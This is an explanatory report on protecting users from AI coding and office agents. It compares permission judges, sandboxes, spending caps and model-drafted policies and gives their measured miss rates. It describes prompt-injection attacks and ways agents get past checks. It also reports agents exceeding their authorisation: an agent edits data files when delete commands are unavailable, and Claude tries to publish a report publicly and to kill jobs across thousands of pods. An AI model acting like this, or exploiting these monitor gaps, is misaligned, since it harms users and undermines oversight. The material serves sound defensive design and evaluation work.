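The drawback is that the classifier may lack facts that the decision depends on. Anthropic has since supplied a few of them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which changes are at risk. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public or private.

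### The first results and the problem of consent

The two-stage error rates given earlier come from Anthropic's first measurements, in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

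The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it can't reduce misses. On ordinary work the tradeoff looks good, because the second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks. The miss rate is much less certain. The measured 17% is about nine misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30% (at 95% confidence). The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

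In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would do something dangerous, such as overwrite history or delete something, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

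This failure is hard to separate from the judge's main advantage. A fixed ban on force-pushing applies regardless of consent, so it rules out errors in interpreting consent, but it also blocks the programmer who asked for a force-push. A judge that lets the user's words authorize dangerous actions will sometimes read too much into those words. If the office assistant's owner says "settle the outstanding invoices", a judge might decide that this covers the forged one.

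In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests of this kind. They wrote 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs and deleting stale branches. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could match and how much was at stake. For each prompt, an answer key listed the items the user had authorised the agent to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised.

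Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. The classifier never examined 51 of these because they were edits to files in the project folder. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that recorded the data instead. Among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

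Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and their simulated systems kept live records in the project folder, whereas many real projects keep only code there. They also ran each prompt only once, on the version of auto mode available in April. Their results show how badly auto mode could do on ambiguous requests, but don't measure how often it failed in normal use.

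Missing information may explain the failures. The classifier often allowed commands that named a single wrong target, such as a branch belonging to a colleague called Alice, and was somewhat more likely to block commands that affected many items. To recognise that Alice's branch was off limits, it needed the output the agent got from listing the branches, which Anthropic withholds to protect the classifier from manipulation. Better reasoning alone can't supply that information, but asking the user could.

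### What the judge replaces

Anthropic's argument for auto mode depends heavily on what users would do without it. In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August this had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when a decision covers a whole task.

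Many users also avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python".

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

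Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through. However, the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious. The study is good evidence that a judge beats a bored reviewer on blatant cases, but much weaker evidence about an engineer protecting a live system or commands whose danger depends on consent.

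Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference can't all be credited to the judge, because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be severe.

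Sandboxes avoid the problem of inattentive reviewers. Anthropic describes them as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues report that when OpenAI's judge answers requests to leave the sandbox, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. In their tests, the judge denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, expose secrets or upload data. The denial rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletion and tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the judge that the actions it allowed were not serious.

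Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If the agent had needed approval every few minutes, it would have spent most of the night waiting.

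Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

### Why a judge is not a security boundary

Willison, who wants a guarantee rather than a check that usually works, points out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He also describes an attack he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a third-party package tell the agent to download "model files" before running its tests, but the download tool is malicious and steals the user's data. The download looks to the judge like a normal setup step for a task the user requested.

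Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier by giving it more information about its environment. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the change wasn't just a patch for known ones, but a 7% miss rate is far too high for a security boundary.

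With the judge in place, no prompt injection succeeded in 720 attempts on each of three Claude models, but this is weaker evidence for the judge than it appears. In the same evaluation, only 0.09% of attacks on recent Claude models succeeded on average without any permission checks. If that average covers the same three models, about two of the 2,160 attempts would have succeeded without the judge, so it had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This is better evidence that permission checks can help, though Auto-review also restores the sandbox, which may account for some of the drop. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that Rehberger's later success rates for attacks designed to beat auto mode came from only five runs per configuration. That is too few for a reliable rate, but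 enough to show that auto mode can fail.

Both companies acknowledge the limitation. OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, since it could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that a developer's own exceptions can override an organisation's soft-deny rules, so the combination is "not a hard policy boundary". For actions that must never run, it tells administrators to use fixed deny rules, which take effect before the classifier and can't be overridden.

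At launch, Anthropic also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or it had too little information about the surroundings. In its March engineering post, Anthropic added that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It repeated this caution for production systems in August, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automated runs, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit and a configuration for US health data still started in manual mode.

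Some of auto mode's satisfied users set similar limits. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro use fixed rules to deny recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A platform manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. This restriction would cover much of the office assistant's work. A programmer can usually reverse a bad edit through version control, but the assistant's owner can't recall an email or count on recovering a payment. A judge may therefore protect the owner less well than auto mode's record in coding suggests.

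## The case for capping the damage and judging within the cap

Many developers use fixed limits to cap how much an agent can spend, reach or destroy, and a judge to make harm rarer within those limits. The office assistant's spending cap, for example, limits the loss from forged invoices that the judge misses.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. But the possible damage, which security engineers call the *blast radius*, grows as developers give agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. In April 2026, it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview,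 too large for release.

### Chance times damage

In its simplest form, the argument is that

expected harm = P(a harmful action gets through) × damage if it does.

A judge lowers the first factor and a cap lowers the second. If the damage can't exceed some amount *C*, the expected harm can't exceed P × *C*, and even a judge that fails every time can't push the loss above *C*. This *C* is the damage bound. (Some hard limits act on the first factor too. Taking away the transfer tool reduces the chance of a bad transfer to zero.)

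Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, split the damage further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapt a formula banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan that would be lost and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, meaning the records, accounts or money the agent can reach. Severity falls if someone can detect the harm and undo it in time, so backups reduce the damage, as caps do.

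The factors are correlated because an attacker who hijacks an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence that would help someone reverse them, and looks for unused permissions to exploit. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this with illustrative numbers, putting 3% of sessions under attack. Multiplying the average factors together gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual expected loss in the simulation was $1,775. Attacks also accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The size of the gap depends on the numbers they chose, but its cause is general. A cap takes effect in the sessions where everything else has gone wrong, so estimating its value from an average session understates it.

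Nagaraj and Lee also prove that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, but their proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action. A judge that reads each transfer before it runs can stop some, so the proof mainly rules out relying on detection and repair afterwards.

### Repeated attempts

The two factors behave very differently when an agent keeps trying. Take the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode at launch. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the classifier misses each one independently at that rate, the chance that at least one gets through is

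1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

Even with the 11% miss rate from Anthropic's later study of blatantly dangerous commands, the result is 69%.

Measured attack success rates also rise with repeated attempts, though more slowly than the formula predicts. Anthropic reports that prompt injections succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance of exactly 0.1%, the success rate after 100 attempts would be 9.5%. These figures measure the agent's own resistance rather than a judge's, but they show that a low failure rate can grow more than fiftyfold under persistent attack.

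A cap on total damage doesn't weaken in this way. Suppose that forged invoices for €900 each arrive on a single day and the assistant tries to pay all of them. The cap of €2,000 a day allows at most two of these payments, and the judge independently misses 17% of the forgeries. The expected losses are then:

| Forged invoices | No checks | Judge only | Cap only | Judge and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
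| 1 | €900 | €153 | €900 | €153 |
| 10 | €9,000 | €1,530 | €1,800 | €1,235 |
| 100 | €90,000 | €15,300 | €1,800 | €1,800 |

With one invoice, only the judge reduces the loss. With a hundred, two forgeries will almost certainly get past the judge, so only the cap limits the loss. With ten, adding the cap to the judge reduces the expected loss only slightly, but it reduces the worst case from €9,000 to €1,800.

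The cap has to apply to a running total, because a limit of €2,000 per transfer would allow all hundred payments. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a damage score and each agent a budget, and deducts the score from the budget before an action runs. If an agent delegates work to another, the second agent cannot have a wider scope or a larger remaining budget than the first.

A daily cap also resets, so the most the assistant can lose depends on how quickly someone would notice. If nobody looks at the account for thirty days, the assistant can lose €60,000.

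### Three ways to contain an agent

Anthropic uses three kinds of containment, which differ in how much access the agent needs and how well its users can judge what it does.

The most restrictive option is a temporary container. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat product, the code runs on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. A security layer called gVisor separates the code from the server's operating system, and the container's files last only for the session. The code can therefore do very little damage, but it also can't access the user's own files or keep its work between sessions.

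Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the user's machine. It originally let the agent read freely and asked the user to approve every edit, command and network connection. To reduce these permission prompts, Anthropic added a sandbox in which the operating system confines edits to the workspace and blocks network access by default. Most commands inside the sandbox run without approval, and Anthropic reports that prompts fell by 84%. That figure measures interruptions rather than harm prevented, but it suggests that most of a coding agent's work fits inside a simple boundary.

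A privileged process outside this sandbox decides, for each command, whether to enforce the restrictions. Anthropic explains in the sandbox's documentation that Claude can ask to rerun a failed command without them. The user decides on the request in manual mode and a classifier decides in auto mode, though a strict setting removes this option. The sandbox is also off by default, doesn't cover Claude's built-in file tools, and by default lets commands run unprotected if it can't start. An owner who wants a firm limit on damage therefore has to change several settings.

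Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the real computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder, and login credentials stay outside it. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow edits but not deletions. Two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work even if the agent took complete control of that system.

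In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. Anthropic designed it this way because it didn't expect office workers to be able to judge a shell command. If users can waive a limit they don't understand, an attacker only has to get the agent to ask for an exception, which wouldn't work here because no component could grant one.

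Anthropic later gave up part of this design. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved out local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, because they were hard to audit inside and some of them had to reach programs on the real machine. Anthropic says moving the main program had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. But it doesn't confine the connectors, so the limit on damage now depends on which ones the user or administrator installs.

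### Google's two layers

A year earlier, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) proposed a similar division, arguing against relying on rules or models alone. It places a *policy engine*, which applies fixed rules, outside the model to limit the worst-case damage. In the paper's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Another rule stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has read something from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

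When an agent reads a document and then sends an email, a simple rule can't distinguish a task the user requested ("summarize and send") from data theft, so Díaz and colleagues use models for their second layer. They train the agent on examples of attacks, use smaller models to look for signs of manipulation, and suggest having a model predict whether a plan will end badly. A worrying prediction can trigger stricter rules. They argue for this combination but don't measure how well it works.

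Google applies this idea in its Chrome browser. Browsers normally enforce the *same-origin policy*, which prevents one website from reading or controlling another. An agent that works across a user's open accounts can undo this protection. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that, in the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that hijacked the agent could use it to steal content from other sites or take actions on them. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on one, ChatGPT Atlas.

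*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two main defences. The first limits the agent to sites relevant to its task. Some of these sites are read-only, and on others the agent can also click and type. If a shopping task involves a recipe site and a supermarket, a hijacked agent shouldn't be able to open the user's email. The second is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent has to make a new plan.

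Several fixed checks apply alongside these defences. The agent can't visit a web address it has composed itself unless the address is already publicly known, since a made-up address could carry private data. It also needs the user's confirmation before opening a site listed as sensitive, such as a bank's, or signing in with a saved password.

However, the set of sites is only partly a hard limit. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant, and code enforces the decision. If that model wrongly admits the user's email site, the set expands to include it. Chrome's limit on damage therefore depends partly on a judge, although the judge only has to be right once per site rather than once per action. The first release was also simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites on which the agent could act.

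### Checks in tiers

Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, arranges checks by how much interpretation they require. The program that runs the agent's language model has no tools of its own. It sends proposals to a separate program, which can put them through up to four tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow or deny an action by its type and target. One rule denies all access to the folder that holds login keys.
2. A set of 37 patterns and a small trained classifier look for danger, and either can block the action.
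3. A language model judges actions that the rules assign to it or that leave the classifier unsure. It sees only the action, not the conversation.
4. A human decides any case that remains, and the system treats five minutes of silence as a refusal.

An error at any tier blocks the action. The system also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, so the user can restore it if all four tiers fail.

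Fokou tested this by submitting 280 harmful actions directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. With default settings, the system blocked 277 of them and none of 50 harmless actions. When Fokou applied the classifier to every type of action, the system blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 harmless ones (36%), mostly because the classifier had learned to recognise injected text rather than dangerous actions. The default result is less certain than it looks, because wrongly blocking none of 50 harmless actions is compatible with a true error rate of about 6%, and because Fokou had added rules to close gaps found in earlier testing.

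Of the blocked attacks, the fixed rules stopped 43, the second tier 163, the language model 73 and the human one. Fokou counts the first two tiers as deterministic and credits them with 73.6% of the total. But the second tier includes a trained model, so it is partly a judge, even if its answers are repeatable. The fixed rules, based only on type and target, stopped just 15%. Parallax is therefore better evidence for combining different checks than for relying mainly on fixed rules.

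It also reduces the chance of harm more than it caps the damage. Fokou leaves quotas and rate limits to other software, so it wouldn't limit the total of a series of small payments that each looked acceptable. Restoring the saved copies can't unsend an email, so Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

### How coarse a limit should be

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest sandbox in which an agent can still complete its task. That sandbox differs from task to task, so someone has to keep adjusting the limit and may get an adjustment wrong or leave a temporary exception in place. A looser limit that stays the same for months may protect the owner better. The best places for such a limit are boundaries that seldom change with the task, such as those around credentials, networks and money.

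An agent can't leak a credential it never holds. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code uploads a programmer's work. The agent has only a restricted credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch, then attaches the real credential. Google recommends a similar arrangement for an agent that issues refunds, in which tamper-resistant hardware holds the agent's signing key. A hijacked agent could still request a signature for a fraudulent refund, but an attacker couldn't copy the key and keep using it elsewhere.

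Network limits and file limits only work together. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can read the user's login keys and send them out, and one with unrestricted file access can alter files outside the sandbox, escape and regain network access. Attackers can also extract files through an approved address. After this happened, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything anyone can do through it.

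Money is the easiest of the three to limit because amounts add up. The assistant's owner could keep €2,000 in a separate account with no overdraft and give the assistant access only to that account. The bank would then enforce the limit, and a bug in the action gate couldn't raise it.

### Harms that fit inside the cap

Any limit loose enough to be useful leaves room for some harm. With money, the owner can decide in advance how much to risk. Two forged invoices cost €1,800, and a business may well accept that loss in return for an assistant that pays its bills.

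A cap of twenty emails a day does little to protect confidential information, because a single email can reveal an entire customer list. Restricting what the assistant can read and whom it can write to helps more, but an assistant that prepares the payroll has to read the salaries. Even if an allowlist limits its emails to people in the company directory, it can still send salary data to the wrong colleague.

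Anthropic describes cases of this kind that auto mode stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and to delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A cap on how many jobs an agent can stop in an hour would have limited the damage in the second case, but a cap on uploads would not have helped in the first, because one upload is enough to leak the report. On Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale for the severity of harm, leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

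The same problem arises in Cowork's virtual machine. A hijacked agent can still damage anything in the folder the user has shared. If that folder contains the only copy of a firm's accounts, the worst case is losing them, and a backup would reduce that damage more than stronger isolation would.

For harms like these, the judge is the only automatic check, and its miss rate matters as much as it would without a cap. The owner can accept the risk, remove the capability or require human approval. Díaz and colleagues and Fokou all choose human approval for irreversible actions. A sandbox that removes most routine prompts may make people take the remaining ones more seriously, but the 84% reduction in prompts doesn't show that it does.

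A cap on each agent also doesn't cap an organisation's total losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so using more of them doesn't spread the risk. If fifty assistants each have a limit of €2,000 a day, one convincing type of fraud could cost their owner up to €100,000 in a day. A limit on the shared account would prevent this.

The owner could also reduce the possible harm by setting a tighter limit for each task. An assistant told to pay three particular invoices needs permission for only those three payments, not for any payments up to €2,000. The tighter limit would block payment of a fourth, forged invoice of any amount, but someone would have to write a new limit for every task.

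## The case for letting models write the limits and code enforce them

A model could write those limits. It would read the owner's request and draft a policy for that task alone, which fixed code would then apply to each action. People who favour this approach think developers don't have to choose between rules and judgment, because the model uses judgment once, when it writes the rules.

Suppose the office assistant's owner writes, "Pay the Acme invoice and let Dana know." The process has four steps:

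1. A drafting model reads the request and the descriptions of the assistant's tools. It doesn't read the inbox, the invoice or anything else that an outsider could have written.
2. The model writes a policy. The assistant may read invoices, make one transfer to Acme for the amount on an invoice it has read, and send one email to Dana. Everything else is off limits.
3. A checker tests the policy. It might confirm that every tool the policy names exists, and that no rule permits a transfer above €2,000.
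4. The assistant starts work, and the engine compares each proposed action with the policy without consulting a model.

If a planted instruction now leads the assistant to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, the engine blocks the email because the policy allows email only to Dana. A forged Acme invoice is harder to stop. The payment fails if the drafting model wrote the policy to require the bank account that the owner has on file for Acme, but it may succeed if the model specified only the name "Acme".

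### Drafting a policy for one task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed an early version called Conseca. In their example, Alice asks an agent to answer her urgent work emails. A model drafts a policy that allows email only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English so that a person can review it. (A hijacked agent could satisfy the rule about subject lines by adding the word.)

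The test of Conseca covered only 20 file and email tasks. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Under a looser fixed policy that forbade only deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks, but it also obeyed a planted email that asked it to forward security reports. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

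Requests like that one are difficult because the drafting model can't tell what the emails will ask for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. If the owner says "do what Dana's email asks", the first policy might allow the assistant only to find and read that email. If the email asks for a payment, the model can then propose a rule that permits it.

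An attacker's text could prompt a revision too, so Progent checks each one with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A revised policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval. Even if an attacker completely fools the drafting model, the policy can't become looser without that approval.

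Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these runs, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results measure how well GPT-4o drafted policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed nothing. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its limits when it updates them. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the expansion. The first policy, without revisions, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%,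 so most of the benefit came from rules the model drafted before it saw any untrusted text.

No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never approve unrestricted transfers or a malicious recipient. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few decisions to make.

### What a checker can prove

A model can also draft standing rules that apply to every task, which leaves more time to check them. In ActGov, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe, a model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of past failures. An SMT solver then tests the rules against safety assertions that people have set in advance. For the office assistant, one assertion might be that no email goes to an address taken from an untrusted document. For each assertion *S*, the solver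 looks for a situation *r* and a decision *v* that are consistent with the rules *P* but violate the assertion:

∃ *r*, *v* : *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*S*(*r*, *v*).

If it finds a counterexample, the model revises the rules. If it finds none for any assertion, administrators review the rules and freeze them.

The solver can cover every case because ActGov describes each action with a fixed set of facts, each with only a few possible values. Code computes some of these facts, such as whether a tool sends data outside. But while the agent is running, a model reads text to determine others, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted source. If the model gets one of these facts wrong, a correct rule can produce the wrong decision, and the proof doesn't cover that error.

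Zhang and colleagues refined the rules on half of each benchmark's combinations of tasks and attacks, with human review, and tested them on the other half. They also tested each set of rules on the other benchmark. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the results were:

| Benchmark | Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
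| AgentDyn | Refined on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Refined on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Refined on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Refined on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

Almost no attacks succeeded under any set of rules, but rules refined on one benchmark blocked most of the work on the other. Even on the benchmark used to refine the rules, the agent's task completion rate fell by 12 to 17 percentage points. In tests of Progent, the same agent completed 81.6% of AgentDojo tasks but only 21.7% of AgentDyn tasks, which depend heavily on instructions that the agent finds while working.

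*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates written instructions into Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's gateway. A model drafts rules from the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and any policy documents. A deterministic critic then checks the syntax and the tool and argument names, and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second critic, this one a model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

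They tested this on an 88-rule policy that Hong and colleagues had written for an agent that handles medical records. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents that had worked under the hand-coded rules, and their Cedar rules blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs. They take this as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy. (Not every Cedar rule was a translation of the policy, because a model transcribed some from Hong and colleagues' code.)

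The Cedar rules also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. Because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how much work a live agent could have done. The test measures coverage, and a policy that blocks every change would do well on it.

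A deterministic critic can't check whether a rule is the one people wanted. The medical policy allows the use of patient data only for patient care. According to a comment in the published code, earlier rules listed forbidden purposes and so accepted unlisted ones that an agent might invent, such as "research" or "audit". Such a list can be valid and free of contradictions, so the critic wouldn't reject it. The researchers replaced it with an allowlist containing one purpose. An SMT solver could have found the gap only if someone had thought to write the right assertion.

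*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism of the whole field. Developers usually rely on a model to translate from ordinary language, without anyone validating its output.

### When the drafter misreads the request

A judge might take "settle the outstanding invoices" to cover a forged invoice, and a model drafting the rules could make the same mistake. It could write a rule that allows the assistant to pay any invoice in the inbox, up to the cap. The rule and the judge would then both allow the forged payment, because both layers share the same error.

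Suppose the drafted rule misses 10% of harmful actions, and half of these misses come from a misreading that the judge shares. If the judge misses 10% of the rest, the joint miss rate is

0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 5.5%,

compared with 1% if the two were independent. None of the tests described here measured this overlap.

The agent may misread a request in the same way as the model that writes its policy. Progent's main tests used the same model for both jobs. If that model thinks "clean up the old branches" includes a colleague's branch, the agent could try to delete it and the policy could allow the deletion. Tests with planted instructions are little help in measuring this problem, because the harmful idea comes from outside the agent. Yet misread consent caused most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined.

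One reply is that attackers can't influence a model that drafts the policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include both of Conseca's authors, acknowledge in *Sapien* that using one model to constrain another "may seem circular". But their drafting model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, and writing a policy is a narrower job than carrying out a long task.

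Sapien was tested against an attacker with complete control of the agent. A policy ruled out an attack if it allowed no sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Policies drafted by four models ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the attacks misused tools that the tasks required. Policies drafted by one model ruled out 65% of the 212 attacks there, twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools. Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents did.

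This is good evidence that early drafting protects against manipulation, because the agent's own resistance does not count toward the test result. The protection weakens when a user tells the agent to follow instructions stored elsewhere, as in "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien drafts the rest of the policy after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the permissions.

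Drafting the policy early doesn't prevent honest misreadings, and it can cause some, because the model has to guess at data it hasn't seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". Other policies were too loose. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't limit who the new recipient could be. Another misnamed an argument, which left the real one unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool's definition would catch the misnamed argument but not the missing limit on recipients.

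A second reply is that people can review a policy before the agent acts, but they can't review a judge's verdicts in advance. One review per task could replace dozens of permission prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, so they might read a policy more carefully than they read prompts, though many probably reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. The office assistant's owner would still have to notice that a rule specified Acme's name and not its account number. Conseca's plain-English reasons could help, but only if they match the rules, and Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that.

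The third reply is to reuse policies. A company could ask an expert to check one template, such as "pay one invoice from a known supplier, to the account on file", and let a model fill in the supplier each time. The model would have less room for error, but it could still choose the wrong template. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusable templates as future work, mainly to save time, since Sapien spent 43–100 seconds drafting a policy for an average AgentDojo task. ActGov's results suggest that a company would need templates for most of its ordinary tasks, because rules carried over to unfamiliar work blocked most of that work.

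### Who gets to write the rules

Wang and colleagues surveyed production systems and found that how reliably a policy is enforced depends largely on who writes it. Developers and administrators write configuration files and code, which fixed engines can enforce. End users mostly write ordinary prose, such as the instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, and the agent's own model has to interpret and obey it. Wang and colleagues conclude that end users can't get the most reliable enforcement without programming skills or administrator privileges.

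Their own data suggest the divide is slightly less sharp. They attribute four production mechanisms to end users, and fixed code enforces two of them: a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and permission flags in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. But a list of commands can't express "pay Acme only what this invoice says".

Model-drafted policies could give end users that ability. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found four research papers that proposed them, including Conseca, and no production system that used them. This count seems to leave out an AWS feature that converts rules in ordinary language into Cedar. AWS had opened the feature to all customers the month before (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS offers it to security, compliance and operations teams for standing rules on tool access, whereas the office assistant's owner needs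 a policy for each request.

Wang and colleagues also cite a system whose model-generated rules included only 71% of the necessary constraints. An owner can limit the damage from such omissions with a few permanent rules that no drafted policy can override, which Progent supports. If one of those rules is the €2,000 daily cap, a badly drafted policy could still let the assistant pay the forged €900 invoice but not empty the account.

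## Which decisions a fixed rule can settle in principle

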